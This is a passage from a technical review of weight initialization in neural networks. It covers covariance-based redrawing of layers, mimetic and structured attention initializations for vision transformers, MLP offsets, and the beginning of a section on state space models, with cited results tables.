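Depthwise filters are easy to redraw because each input position, such as the top left pixel, has the same meaning in every network. Layers that mix channels are harder to redraw because channel 17 may respond to edges in one network and to the colour green in another. A covariance measured over the channels of the first network is therefore meaningless in the second.

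*A Rainbow in Deep Network Black Boxes* (Guth, Ménard and colleagues, 2024) proposes a model of trained networks that gets around this problem. It builds on the older method of random features, where a layer keeps its random weights and only the final classifier learns. In a "rainbow network", each unit's weights are still drawn independently at random, but from a distribution shaped by training. In the simplest version, this distribution is a Gaussian with a learned covariance $C_j$ for layer $j$. The layers depend on one another only through rotations, which translate each covariance into the coordinates of the layer below.

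To redraw a trained network, Guth and colleagues sample the first layer from its covariance and pass the training images through it. They then look for the rotation $\hat A_1$ that brings the new layer's outputs as close as possible to those of the trained layer on the same images. This is a standard least-squares problem with an exact solution. They rotate the next covariance accordingly, sample the second layer, and continue upwards:

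$$\hat C_j=\hat A_{j-1}^T\,C_j\,\hat A_{j-1},\qquad W_j=G_j\,\hat C_j^{1/2},$$

where $G_j$ is a matrix of independent standard normal numbers. Suppose the trained second layer reads only the first of two channels, so that $C_2$ has 4 and 0 on its diagonal. If the redrawn first layer happens to put the same information into its second channel, the rotation swaps the two, and $\hat C_2$ has 0 and 4 on its diagonal. The new second layer then reads the right channel.

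The method needs wide layers. The similarity between a layer's responses to two images is a sum over its units, and with many units the sum is nearly the same for any weights drawn from the same distribution. Two layers that give the same similarity for every pair of images can differ only by a rotation, which the next layer undoes. Guth and colleagues proved that rainbow networks with the same distributions approach the same function as their layers grow wider.

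Guth and colleagues tested the model on scattering networks, in which fixed wavelets do the spatial filtering and training sets only the weights between channels. A trained network with seven hidden layers reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Redrawing every layer from the covariances of a single trained network gave 85%, and retraining the final classifier raised this to 89%. Most methods with unlearned features stay below 83%, although one has reached 90%. Unlike Trockman and colleagues, they trained nothing around the redrawn layers except the classifier in the 89% result. But to find the rotations, they needed the trained network's responses to the training images at every layer, so the new network depended on more than the covariances.

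The way these networks train helps explain the result. Guth and colleagues found that a layer's weights mostly stretched along a few directions during training, while the units kept their positions relative to one another. Undoing the stretch nearly recovers the random starting weights, so most of what the layer learned is in its covariance. In a smaller network whose layers had 128 channels, about 30 directions accounted for nearly all the accuracy, and the others seemed to be left over from the random start. This supports the view that a wide network's covariance contains noise worth removing. The principal directions of a layer's inputs, which can be computed without labels, were also a good guide to the directions that mattered, especially in early layers. This agrees with what Maennel and colleagues proved for the first layer.

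The match was worse in narrower networks. On ImageNet, a single Gaussian per layer was inadequate at the widths people use in practice. Guth and colleagues also don't expect a single Gaussian to work for ordinary convolutional networks, which learn spatial filters with particular orientations and frequencies. A Gaussian fitted to a set of horizontal and vertical edge detectors would mostly produce mixtures of the two. The recurring filter shapes that Babaiee and colleagues catalogued form clusters, as these edge detectors do. Covariance transfer still works, probably because the rest of the network adapts to the new filters during training and can use mixtures.

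### Two numbers per matrix

Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, kept even less of a trained network. They pretrained T5-Small, a language model with 60 million parameters, on artificial tasks. In one of these, called Set, the model has to repeat a string of random tokens without duplicates, so that "a a c b a b" becomes "a c b". Averaged over six later tasks, pretraining on Set provided 65% of the benefit of pretraining on ordinary text.

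Wu and colleagues then computed the mean and standard deviation of each weight matrix in the Set-trained model and filled a new model with independent random numbers that matched them. This recovered an average of 39% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining, but the share varied widely between tasks. In the table, summaries are scored by word overlap with a reference summary, and the other tasks by the percentage of exactly correct answers.

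| Task | Random | One lowered layer-norm value | Mean and standard deviation | All Set-trained weights | Pretrained on text | Share from mean and standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing news | 18.9 | 28.2 | 29.4 | 32.8 | 35.8 | 62% |
| Turning commands into formal code | 38.6 | 56.4 | 67.3 | 71.7 | 81.0 | 68% |
| Turning questions into database queries | 25.8 | 30.6 | 63.0 | 73.6 | 82.3 | 66% |
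| Reading comprehension | 16.0 | 28.2 | 31.1 | 48.2 | 77.4 | 25% |
| Translating Java to C# | 57.6 | 57.0 | 58.4 | 58.8 | 61.2 | 22% |
| Planning chemical syntheses | 39.0 | 39.4 | 38.7 | 40.5 | 43.5 | −7% |

The shares for the last two tasks mean little, because pretraining on text adds fewer than five points there. The failure on reading comprehension is more informative, because pretraining on text adds 61 points and drawing weights from the means and standard deviations recovers only a quarter of that, with large differences between runs.

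The scale of the weights accounts for nearly all of this effect. On the two tasks where Wu and colleagues tried it, setting the means of the weight matrices to zero and keeping only the standard deviations (and, for layer norms, the average value) worked about as well. Using one scale for the whole model mostly failed, so different parts need the right scales relative to one another.

The learned factors in the layer norm before each attention layer were especially important. They multiply the tokens' vectors, and T5 starts them at 1. After synthetic pretraining, their average was below 0.4 in most layers. Wu and colleagues set all of them to 0.2 in an otherwise standard random model and recovered 21% of the benefit of pretraining on average. This probably helps because each attention score comes from multiplying two of these vectors together, so a factor of 0.2 shrinks every score to 4%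 of its size. A token that would have received about 150 times as much attention as another then receives only 1.2 times as much. Attention therefore starts out spread almost evenly across all tokens, instead of concentrated on a few that happen to score highly under the random weights.

A single number recovers a fifth of pretraining's benefit, so T5's default scales were evidently poor for these tasks, and pretraining helped partly by correcting them. A better default would have made the measured benefit of pretraining smaller.

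Wu and colleagues caution against crediting the remaining 61% to knowledge, or to anything other than a good starting point. Other causes could explain the gap, but a richer set of statistics might close it. Their statistics also came from a model trained on Set, and even that model's full weights provide only 65% of the benefit.

### Learning a distribution or memorizing it

Two numbers per matrix, or one covariance per layer, describe trained weights only crudely. Several groups have tried to learn a much more detailed description by training generative models, like those that produce images, on collections of trained networks. The networks these models generate often perform about as well as trained ones without any further training. If the models had learned what trained weights have in common, they would be a powerful version of the methods above.

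Zeng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Modeling of Weights*, tested four of these generators and found that they mostly reproduce their training networks. A generator that had learned the distribution should produce networks that differ from its training examples about as much as those examples differ from one another. One of the four, HyperDiffusion, generates small networks that each encode a 3D shape. It produced 94.4% of its outputs within a distance of 10 of some training network, while any two training networks were more than 50 apart. The generated networks also encoded almost the same shapes as their nearest training examples.

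Zeng and colleagues compared the generators with the simple alternative of adding random noise to a trained network's weights. For three of the four generators, the noisy copies performed about as well as equally novel generated networks, and sometimes better. Changing the generators' size, training time or regularization did not solve the problem, and neither did training them on the same networks with their units in different orders.

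Covariance transfer avoids this kind of memorization because a covariance is too small to store individual filters. The covariance for a layer of $9\times 9$ filters has 3,321 numbers, while HyperDiffusion's generator has 1.4 billion parameters. However, the new filters are useful only after the rest of the network has trained around them. Redrawn scattering networks come closest to avoiding both problems, since they have new weights in every layer and keep most of the original accuracy.

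Weights drawn from a Gaussian can still reproduce the trained values. The fourth generator, p-diff, did beat noisy copies, but it had trained on 300 snapshots from consecutive steps of a single training run. Zeng and colleagues matched its results by fitting a separate Gaussian to each weight across the snapshots. If one weight is 0.70, 0.71 and 0.72 in three snapshots and another is −1.31, −1.30 and −1.29, new draws will be close to 0.71 and −1.30, so they reproduce the trained network with a little noise. Wu and colleagues instead fitted each Gaussian to all the entries of a matrix together, so a new draw keeps no information about which value belonged where.

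## Formulas that imitate trained weights in vision models

Because filter covariances transferred so easily between networks, Trockman and colleagues tried to construct them without a trained network. They replaced the measured covariance with a formula based on what they had seen in trained filters, and Trockman and Kolter took the same approach to attention layers. Initializing a network with these formulas requires no data, but the researchers chose a few of the constants by training networks and comparing their accuracy.

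### Filters from Gaussian bumps

Trockman and colleagues reproduce the main features of the measured covariances, such as the negative patch in the centre, with one shape, a Gaussian bump. For a pixel $p$ at distance $|p|$ from the centre of the filter, the bump has height

$$z_p=\exp\Big(-\frac{|p|^2}{2\sigma}\Big),$$

where $\sigma$ sets its width. The covariance of two pixels $p$ and $q$ then takes four steps.

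1. Centre a bump on $p$ and take its height at $q$, which is $c_{pq}=\exp(-|p-q|^2/2\sigma)$. This is the part that moves with the pixel. Distances wrap around at the filter's edges.
2. Subtract half of a bump that always stays in the centre, which leaves $c_{pq}-\tfrac12 z_q$.
3. Multiply by $z_p$, so that central pixels vary more than outer ones.
4. Average the result with the one for $q$ and $p$ in the opposite order, because a covariance has to be symmetric.

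Together these give

$$\Sigma_{pq}=\tfrac12\big[(z_p+z_q)\,c_{pq}-z_pz_q\big].$$

In a filter of five pixels in a row, with a bump that falls to half its height one pixel from the centre, the pixel just left of the centre has covariances of 0.13, 0.38, 0.13, −0.09 and 0.00 with the five pixels from left to right. Its covariance is positive with its neighbours and negative with the pixel on the other side of the centre. The covariance matrix can have negative eigenvalues, which would mean a negative variance in some direction, so the sampling step sets them to zero.

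The bump widens with depth. Its width is $\sigma(d)=\sigma_0+v_\sigma d+\tfrac12a_\sigma d^2$, where $d$ runs from 0 in the first layer to 1 in the last. Most of the CIFAR-10 experiments used $\sigma_0=0.08$, $v_\sigma=0.37$ and $a_\sigma=2.9$, so $\sigma$ grows from 0.08 to 1.9. One pixel from the centre, the bump has 0.2% of its full height in the first layer and 77% in the last. The first layer's filters are therefore little more than one random number in the middle, and they pass the image on almost unchanged.

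Trockman and colleagues chose these constants by looking at trained filters and then running a small search, but nearly every setting they tried in a ConvMixer beat standard random filters. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy in percent after 200 epochs for ConvMixers with 256 filters per layer.

| Layers and filter size | Trainable, random start | Trainable, formula | Frozen, random | Frozen, formula | Frozen copies of trained filters |
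|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, 3×3 | 93.08 | 92.84 | 92.38 | 92.09 | 92.47 |
| 8 layers, 9×9 | 92.65 | 93.21 | 90.04 | 93.00 | 92.05 |
| 8 layers, 15×15 | 91.79 | 92.94 | 87.64 | 93.02 | 90.94 |
| 24 layers, 9×9 | 93.12 | 94.12 | 90.86 | 94.03 | 92.53 |
| 24 layers, 15×15 | 92.03 | 93.66 | 88.18 | 94.16 | 91.19 |

With large filters, frozen filters from the formula beat trainable filters that started from random noise by 0.4 to 2.1 points. In the deepest network with the largest filters, they also beat filters that started from the formula and then trained. They beat frozen copies of trained filters too, which gives a recovered share of 147% for the 8-layer network with $9\times9$ filters. The formula is evidently more than a compressed record of one trained network. Part of its advantage may be its smoothness, since trained filters keep some noise from their random start.

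Frozen filters mostly lost their advantage over trainable ones in networks that split the image into single pixels instead of $2\times2$ patches. With $3\times3$ filters, the formula did slightly worse than random weights. Trockman and colleagues believe that filters this small have a fundamentally different structure.

On ImageNet, the accuracy gain depended on depth and training time. After 50 epochs with trainable filters, ConvMixers with 512 filters per layer gained 0.4 points with 12 layers, 1.8 with 24 and 3.8 with 32. The small ConvNeXt-Atto lost 1.9 points. ConvNeXt-Tiny gained 1.1 points after 50 epochs but less than 0.1 after 150. Frozen filters again did well in deep networks, reaching 73.1% in a 32-layer ConvMixer with 1,024 filters per layer, compared with 72.2% for randomly initialized trainable filters.

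The formula misses some learned structure on ImageNet. In three networks with frozen filters, it provided 66% to 83% of the benefit of copied filters, while covariances measured in trained networks provided 82% to 96%. A few Gaussian bumps cannot produce the checkerboards in the later layers of ImageNet networks.

### The attention recipe

For attention, Trockman and Kolter wanted the query-key product to have a positive diagonal and the value-projection product a negative one. The simplest way to get a positive diagonal is to use the same random matrix for queries and keys, but this fixes the size of the diagonal relative to the surrounding noise. They therefore set each product directly:

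$$W_QW_K^T\approx\alpha_1Z_1+\beta_1I,\qquad W_VW_{proj}=\alpha_2Z_2-\beta_2I.$$

Here $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ hold independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/d$, where $d$ is the length of a token's vector. All the main vision experiments use $\alpha_1=\beta_1=0.7$ and $\alpha_2=\beta_2=0.4$. A singular value decomposition then splits each product into two factors:

$$\alpha_1Z_1+\beta_1I=U_1S_1V_1^T,\qquad W_Q=U_1^{(k)}\big(S_1^{(k)}\big)^{1/2},\qquad W_K=V_1^{(k)}\big(S_1^{(k)}\big)^{1/2},$$

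$$\alpha_2Z_2-\beta_2I=U_2S_2V_2^T,\qquad W_V=U_2S_2^{1/2},\qquad W_{proj}=S_2^{1/2}V_2^T.$$

The superscript $(k)$ means keeping only the $k$ largest singular values and their directions, because a head's queries and keys have only $k$ dimensions. Each head gets its own $Z_1$. The paper's printed equations swap the labels of the two products and leave out the minus sign and a square root, so the version above follows its description instead.

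In ViT-Tiny, $d$ is 192 and $k$ is 64. The entries of $Z_1$ have a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{192}\approx0.072$. Before truncation, the query-key product therefore has diagonal entries of about 0.7, while the other entries are noise around zero with a standard deviation of about $0.7\times0.072\approx0.05$. Truncation keeps 64 of the 192 directions, which weakens the diagonal. Without any noise, truncation would reduce the average diagonal entry to a third of its value.

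The effect on attention depends on the position embeddings. Let $X$ hold the tokens' content, with independent entries of mean zero and variance 1, and let $P$ hold the position embeddings. If the query-key product has full rank, the expected scores before scaling are

$$\mathbb E\big[(X+P)(\alpha_1Z_1+\beta_1I)(X+P)^T\big]=\beta_1\,\mathbb E\big[XX^T\big]+\beta_1PP^T=\beta_1\big(dI+PP^T\big).$$

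The terms with $Z_1$ average to zero, and so do those that multiply content by position. Two different tokens have unrelated content, so $XX^T$ averages to $d$ on the diagonal and zero elsewhere. The attention map is then roughly

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{\beta_1}{\sqrt k}\big(dI+PP^T\big)\Big).$$

The first term makes each token attend to itself, and the second makes it attend to tokens with similar position embeddings. A sinusoidal embedding consists of pairs $(\sin\omega p,\cos\omega p)$, and each pair adds $\cos\omega(p-q)$ to the entry of $PP^T$ for positions $p$ and $q$. With $\omega=0.5$, this contribution is 1 at the same position, 0.88 one step away, 0.54 two steps away and −0.99 six steps away. Attention therefore starts out local. Random embeddings don't have this effect because those of neighbouring positions are no more alike than those of distant ones.

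The approximation exaggerates how much each token attends to itself. In ViT-Tiny, the first term would add $0.7\times192/8=16.8$ to a token's score for itself, leaving almost no attention for the others. The actual attention maps at initialization have a strong diagonal but also show visible attention to neighbours, probably because truncation weakens the first term and because patches of a real image resemble one another.

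### Accuracy gains and missing pieces

After 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, the standard ViT-Tiny reached 86.07% accuracy from ordinary starting weights and 90.78% with the recipe. Across ten network shapes, the gain ranged from 3.2 points in the smallest to 7.8 in one of the largest. The gain was 6.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 5.6 on Tiny ImageNet, but only 0.4 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs on which the network already scored 96.4% from ordinary starting weights.

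The recipe's gain did not grow as Trockman and Kolter expected when they trained on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. They thought the recipe would help most when data was scarce, since it seems to give the network a useful assumption about images.

They then removed parts of the recipe from a network that reached 91.38% with all of it.

| Starting weights | CIFAR-10 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
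| Full recipe | 91.38 |
| Positive instead of negative value-projection diagonal | 89.65 |
| Query-key pattern only | 89.17 |
| Random position embeddings | 88.70 |
| Sinusoidal embeddings only | 87.39 |
| Value-projection pattern only | 87.23 |

The paper's text does not match these figures. In the text, removing the query-key pattern loses nearly 2 points and removing the value-projection pattern loses about 3.5. In the table, the losses are 4.2 and 2.2 points. The table is more likely to be right, because Trockman and Kolter write in *Mimetic Initialization of MLPs* that the value-projection pattern helped only in combination with the query-key pattern. This matches the table, where the value-projection pattern adds nothing by itself but adds more than 2 points once the query-key pattern is in place. The text and the table agree that both patterns matter.

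The initialization does not need to imitate every feature of trained attention layers. The diagonals weaken with depth in pretrained models, but imitating this did not improve accuracy. The initialization also omits the last layers' tendency to spread the same information to all tokens.

For comparison, Trockman and Kolter copied the attention weights and position embeddings of an ImageNet-pretrained model into a new network and initialized everything else randomly. This network reached 91.15%, compared with 91.38% for the formula. The gap is too small to mean much without repeated runs, but the exact trained values seem to have contributed little beyond the pattern that the formula imitates. Trockman and Kolter see this as some evidence that their recipe is close to optimal for attention layers. However, the copied weights had adapted to trained MLPs and patch embeddings that were not copied,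 so they may help more alongside them. The comparison also does not show how much pretraining contributes through the MLPs.

### Why the gain shrinks on ImageNet

Trockman and Kolter trained ViT-Tiny on ImageNet with both a simple procedure of the kind common for ResNets and DeiT, a longer procedure developed to make vision transformers work on ImageNet. The number of weight updates in the table follows from the number of epochs and the batch size.

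| Procedure | Epochs | Batch size | Weight updates | Ordinary start (%) | Recipe (%) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-style | 150 | 1,024 | about 190,000 | 67.80 | 71.92 | 4.1 |
| ResNet-style | 150 | 640 | about 300,000 | 70.28 | 73.08 | 2.8 |
| DeiT-style | 300 | 1,024 | about 375,000 | 72.08 | 72.65 | 0.6 |

The larger ViT-Small also gained only 0.5 points under DeiT. Trockman and Kolter point out that DeiT uses more epochs and a larger batch, but batch size cannot explain the smaller gain, since the largest gain came with the same batch size. The gain falls as the number of updates rises. With more updates, an ordinary network has more time to learn local attention, so the initialization helps less. DeiT's stronger data augmentation probably contributes too, because it addresses the same weakness in ordinary training. The three rows differ in more than one way, so they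 cannot separate these causes.

A training procedure designed for ordinary random weights may also work poorly for structured ones. *Procedural Core* (2026), which proposes a different structured initialization for vision transformers, argues that other choices of optimizer, augmentation or regularization might preserve more of the initial structure. Gains under a procedure like DeiT would then understate how much a good initialization can help. The ViT-Tiny results fit this idea, since the recipe scored slightly higher after 150 epochs of the simpler procedure than after 300 epochs of DeiT.

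The recipe also transfers poorly to text. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (2026) reports at best a marginal improvement in a model with 400 million parameters.

### Three explanations for the attention recipe

Attention that averages many tokens together makes them more alike with every layer, until they are nearly indistinguishable. This is called rank collapse, and it can prevent training. An identity attention map avoids it because each token attends only to itself, but an exact identity passes no gradient to the queries and keys, so they cannot learn. Trockman and Kolter suggest that their initialization strikes a balance between averaging and an exact identity, but they did not test this explanation separately.

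They did test whether the negative value-projection diagonal merely rescales the tokens. A transformer layer adds its output to its input, so if attention is close to the identity and normalization changes little, the layer computes

$$X+X(\alpha_2Z_2-\beta_2I)=(1-\beta_2)X+\alpha_2XZ_2.$$

With $\beta_2=0.4$, each token shrinks to 60% of its size before the random part is added, but this rescaling explains little of the value-projection pattern's benefit. Trockman and Kolter replaced the pattern with LayerScale, a similar existing method that multiplies each channel of a layer's output by a learned factor. With the best of ten starting values for the factor, the network reached 89.90%, compared with 91.38% for the full recipe and 89.17% for the query-key pattern alone. A variant that rescaled the input instead, which is closer to the equation above, reached 88.68%.

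The other possibility is edge detection. Suppose a token reads 50% from itself and 25% from each of its two neighbours. With a negative diagonal of 0.4, and ignoring the random part, the layer turns the token $x$ and its neighbours $l$ and $r$ into

$$x-0.4\,(0.25\,l+0.5\,x+0.25\,r)=0.8\,x-0.1\,l-0.1\,r.$$

The negative weights on the neighbours emphasize differences between patches, as an edge detector does. With a positive diagonal, the result would be $1.2x+0.1l+0.1r$, which blurs them. Softmax outputs are always positive, so attention cannot subtract a neighbour unless the value and projection matrices reverse the sign.

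To test this, Trockman and Kolter added a learned convolution to ordinary attention, which had an accuracy of 88.1% without it. Accuracy was 87.5% with the convolution inside the softmax, where negative weights could only reduce a share towards zero. It rose to 89.9% with the convolution outside the softmax, where negative weights could subtract. Forcing the outside convolution to be positive lowered accuracy to 75%. This drop supports the value of negative weights, as does the 1.7-point loss from reversing the sign of the diagonal. But 75% is so far below plain attention that the positive convolution must itself have hurt accuracy, perhaps by blurring the tokens too much, so the drop alone doesn't show that the recipe works by detecting edges.

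### Random shifts without a trained model

Jianqiao Zheng, Xueqian Li and Simon Lucey object that imitating trained weights provides no theory of how to initialize a vision transformer. In *Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and Lucey, 2024), they propose basing the initialization on the assumption built into convolutional networks, that nearby pixels are related. George Cazenavette and colleagues inspired this approach by finding that some convolutional networks work well with frozen random filters, as long as the layers that mix channels are trained.

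Their explanation starts from redundancy. Suppose a layer has $D$ channels $x_1,\dots,x_D$, but all of them are mixtures of only $k$ underlying images $z_1,\dots,z_k$, so that $x_i=\sum_ja_{ji}z_j$. Each channel passes through its own filter $H_i$, and channel mixing adds the results with weights $w_i$:

$$y=\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_iH_ix_i=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{D}w_ia_{ji}H_i\Big)z_j.$$

Each underlying image therefore passes through a weighted sum of the fixed filters. A filter of $f\times f$ pixels has $f^2$ entries, so $f^2$ independent filters are enough to build any other filter of that size. For instance, any two-pixel filter $(a,b)$ equals $a(1,0)+b(0,1)$. Channel mixing alone can then produce the same output as trained filters if there are enough copies of each underlying image, which requires roughly $D\ge kf^2$.

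Random filters meet this condition, and so do random impulse filters, which have a single 1 and zeros elsewhere and therefore shift the image. A "box" filter, with the same value everywhere, fails the condition because every copy is the same. *Structured Initialization for Attention in Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and Lucey, 2024) tested this on CIFAR-10 with 8-layer ConvMixers, training the filters in one version and freezing them in the others. The table gives accuracy in percent.

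| Channels and filter size | Trained | Frozen random | Frozen impulse | Frozen box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 channels, 3×3 | 91.76 | 90.72 | 90.68 | 81.70 |
| 256 channels, 8×8 | 92.34 | 88.12 | 87.82 | 78.95 |
| 512 channels, 3×3 | 92.82 | 92.15 | 92.20 | 81.90 |
| 512 channels, 8×8 | 92.96 | 90.09 | 89.61 | 80.10 |

Frozen random filters scored within about a point of trained ones at $3\times3$ but up to 4.2 points lower at $8\times8$, where more channels helped. The condition predicts this pattern because, with 256 channels, it allows 28 underlying images for $3\times3$ filters but only four for $8\times8$ filters.

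It also explains the results with Gaussian bumps. With $3\times3$ filters, random weights already span everything the network needs, and the formula did not help. With 256 channels and $9\times9$ filters, the condition allows only three underlying images, and the formula raised accuracy with frozen filters by 3 points. Structure appears to matter most when a layer has too few channels to build good filters from arbitrary ones.

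The argument leaves out nonlinearities and covers only what channel mixing can represent, not what training will find. The condition also isn't strictly necessary. In their first paper, Zheng and colleagues gave a ConvMixer two different filters per layer, far fewer than a full set, and it still reached almost 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, less than two points below a network with 512. They suggest that the network's depth and nonlinearities made up for the missing filters, or that CIFAR-10 is too easy to need them.

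An impulse filter also suits attention well. Softmax cannot produce negative weights, but it can concentrate nearly all of a token's attention on one other token. Zheng and colleagues therefore give each head a random shift, such as "read from the patch one up and one to the left", and write it as a target attention map $H$. They then look for queries and keys that satisfy

$$\operatorname{softmax}\big(PW_QW_K^TP^T\big)\approx H,$$

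with the position embeddings $P$ standing in for the unknown content of the tokens. The 2024 versions find the matrices by gradient descent, which takes a few seconds and uses no images.

Their second paper compared this with the imitation recipe. The shifts come from $3\times3$ filters, and figures are accuracy in percent.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary start | Mimetic recipe | Random shifts |
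|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ViT-Tiny, 3 heads | 88.63 | 91.16 | 91.62 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Tiny, 3 heads | 66.50 | 70.40 | 68.81 |
| ImageNet, ViT-Tiny, 3 heads | 73.42 | 74.34 | 74.24 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small, 6 heads | 66.81 | 73.86 | 75.97 |
| CIFAR-100, ViT-Small, 16 heads | 67.25 | 72.72 | 75.40 |

With three heads, neither method is clearly better, but with more heads the shifts do better. Zheng and colleagues expected this, since spanning all $3\times3$ filters takes nine different shifts. They also note that splitting a layer into more heads leaves each with fewer dimensions, so the truncation in the mimetic recipe loses more of the diagonal. But three heads supply at most three of the nine shifts, and the method still gained as much as the recipe on CIFAR-10, so spanning the space of filters can't be the whole reason it works.

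Their first paper reports a much larger gap. With frozen attention maps that depended on neither content nor position embeddings, random shifts reached 77.8% on CIFAR-10, the mimetic recipe 61.2% and random maps 61.8%. This is weak evidence about the recipe in ordinary use, because without position embeddings an identity-like query-key product makes each token attend to itself and gives it no preference for its neighbours. When the maps depended equally on content and position, the shifts' lead over the recipe shrank to 2.3 points.

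In *Structured Initialization for Vision Transformers* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), the team replaced gradient descent with a direct solution. It uses a pseudo-inverse, which undoes multiplication by $P$ as far as possible, and computes

$$W_QW_K^T=P^{+}(\alpha H+\beta Z)(P^{+})^T$$

before a singular value decomposition splits the product. In 2024 the same group had rejected such a solution as too inaccurate. The 2025 version also extends the method to other architectures, such as Swin, which computes attention within small windows of the image. It reports clear gains on small and medium-sized datasets and about the same accuracy as standard initialization on ImageNet.

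The paper criticizes earlier methods for copying the distribution of trained weights instead of shaping the attention map, and for relying on pretrained models. The second criticism applies more to methods that copy weights from a larger model than to the mimetic recipe, which was based on patterns in pretrained models but doesn't require one to use. The first overlooks that the recipe also shapes the attention map, through the position embeddings. The mimetic recipe and random shifts both make a new transformer attend to nearby patches, so the success of random shifts suggests that local attention matters more than the particular correlation found in trained weights.

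Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, take the idea further by moving the shifts out of the queries and keys. They add a learnable table $M$, called a mask, to the attention scores:

$$\operatorname{softmax}\Big(\frac{XW_QW_K^TX^T}{\sqrt k}+\log\operatorname{sigmoid}(M)\Big).$$

A large positive entry of $M$ leaves attention between a pair of tokens unchanged, and a large negative one suppresses it. One version kept the mask fixed, and another trained it with the other weights. The table shows ViT-Tiny's best accuracy during training, averaged over three runs.

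| Dataset | Ordinary start | Mimetic recipe | Random shifts in queries and keys | Fixed mask | Learnable mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.93 | 94.98 | 95.03 | 94.60 | 95.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.26 | 79.01 | 79.62 | 79.84 | 82.06 |
| ImageNet-100 | 83.47 | 84.55 | 83.51 | 83.87 | 85.83 |

The mimetic recipe and the random shifts again perform similarly. The recipe's gain on CIFAR-10 is only about 1 point here, compared with 2.5 in Zheng and colleagues' experiments and 4.7 in Trockman and Kolter's. As on ImageNet, the gain is smaller where the ordinary network is stronger.

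Ma and colleagues think the learnable mask works better because its pattern survives training, while a pattern stored in the query and key matrices fades as they learn other things. On small logic puzzles, they found that attention drifted far from its starting pattern within ten epochs when the pattern was stored in these matrices, but stayed close to it with a mask. They did not report the same measurement for images.

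The mask also changes the architecture, so its gain may not come purely from the starting weights. On ImageNet-100, a learned table of scores for relative positions, with no special initialization, reached 86.23%, slightly more than the mask. Initializing that table from the shifts added only 0.3 points. Much of the mask's benefit may therefore come from giving the network a separate place to store spatial preferences. The starting pattern still had some effect, since a weak version of the mask reached only 84.10%.

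Saratchandran and Lucey (2026), in *Conditioned Initialization for Attention*, propose an alternative that uses neither the correlation nor the local pattern. They start each head with independent query and key matrices whose columns are perpendicular and of equal length, and with a value matrix that has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. They aim for a low condition number, the ratio of a matrix's largest singular value to its smallest, which should make optimization more stable. They acknowledge that their theorem only lowers an upper bound on the relevant condition number, but they also measured a lower condition number during training in two networks.

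This initialization outperformed both the default and the mimetic recipe on ImageNet in all five of the larger vision transformers they tried. An initialization can therefore improve on the default without correlating queries and keys. Trockman and Kolter did not design their recipe for the attention variants in three of these models, but the other two, ViT-Base and DeiT-Base, use standard attention.

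### A nonzero mean in the MLP

Imitating the trained weights of MLPs has brought much smaller gains. Trockman and Kolter tried to reproduce the stripes from their 10,000 small networks by adding shared offsets to the MLP's first matrix, $W_1$, in two ways. One draws a separate random offset for each input and applies it to all hidden units. The other adds the same small constant $b$ to every weight, so that the hidden units receive

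$$W_1'x=W_1x+b\,\Big(\sum_ix_i\Big)\mathbf 1,$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a vector of ones. With the input $(3,-1)$ and $b=0.1$, for instance, every hidden unit receives an extra 0.2.

The constant is the cruder imitation, since trained matrices appear to average zero, but Trockman and Kolter used it for most of their experiments because it is simple. In a small ConvNeXt on CIFAR-10, it clearly raised accuracy in runs of 10 to 20 epochs, but the benefit had mostly gone in runs of 50. It lasted longer in a small vision transformer. On ImageNet, the constant made a network with 22 million weights much more accurate early in training, but after 100 epochs accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 68.4% from ordinary starting weights. Combining the constant with the filter formula worked better than either alone in ConvNeXt, and the filter formula kept its advantage in longer runs.

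A shared offset is a single direction in weight space, so training can probably find it quickly without help, whereas a whole set of spatial filters takes longer to learn. But the constant does more than supply a missing bias term. When Trockman and Kolter gave ordinary networks either a learnable multiple of $\sum_ix_i$ or a nonzero starting bias, neither reproduced the gain.

They also tried to copy the negative correlation between $W_1$ and $W_2$ seen in small vision transformers. Replacing $W_1$ with $(W_1 - W_2^\top)/2$ produces this correlation, but it did not improve accuracy. The similar pattern in attention's value and projection matrices does help, at least when combined with the query-key pattern. One possible reason is that attention can subtract a token's neighbours from it, while an MLP processes each token separately and can do little more than shrink it. The LayerScale experiments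 had already shown that shrinking tokens contributes little.

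## State space models that start out resembling attention

A state space model compresses its past input into a state of fixed size, while a transformer keeps every token. State space models therefore need less computation on long inputs, but Mamba, the best-known of them, is poor at copying text and looking up facts from earlier in its input. The state may be too small for these tasks, or training may fail to find weights that use it well. Mimetic initialization can help distinguish these explanations because it changes the starting weights but not the size of the state.

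Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) argued in *Repeat After Me* that the state is too small. They proved that no model can reliably copy random strings that hold more information than its state can. In their experiments with strings of up to 300 letters, transformers also needed only about a hundredth as many examples to learn to copy as the best fixed-state model. But the theorem only matters once the state is full. They estimate that a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, and they warn that a model with enough room may still not learn to use it.

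In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) first replaced the fourth layer of an eight-layer Mamba with a single attention head. This hybrid learned to copy 50-character strings perfectly and could then copy 100-character ones. Its attention head attended to the matching place in the original string, whereas the layers of an ordinary Mamba used only recent input. The team therefore designed starting weights that make a Mamba layer behave more like attention.

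### From a recurrence to an attention map

Each channel of a state space layer receives a number $x_t$ from token $t$, updates its state $h_t$ and produces an output $y_t$:

$$h_t=\bar A_th_{t-1}+\bar B_tx_t,\qquad y_t=C_t^Th_t.$$

The decay $\bar A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $\bar B_t$ how the new token enters it, and $C_t$ how the layer reads from it. After three tokens, the output is

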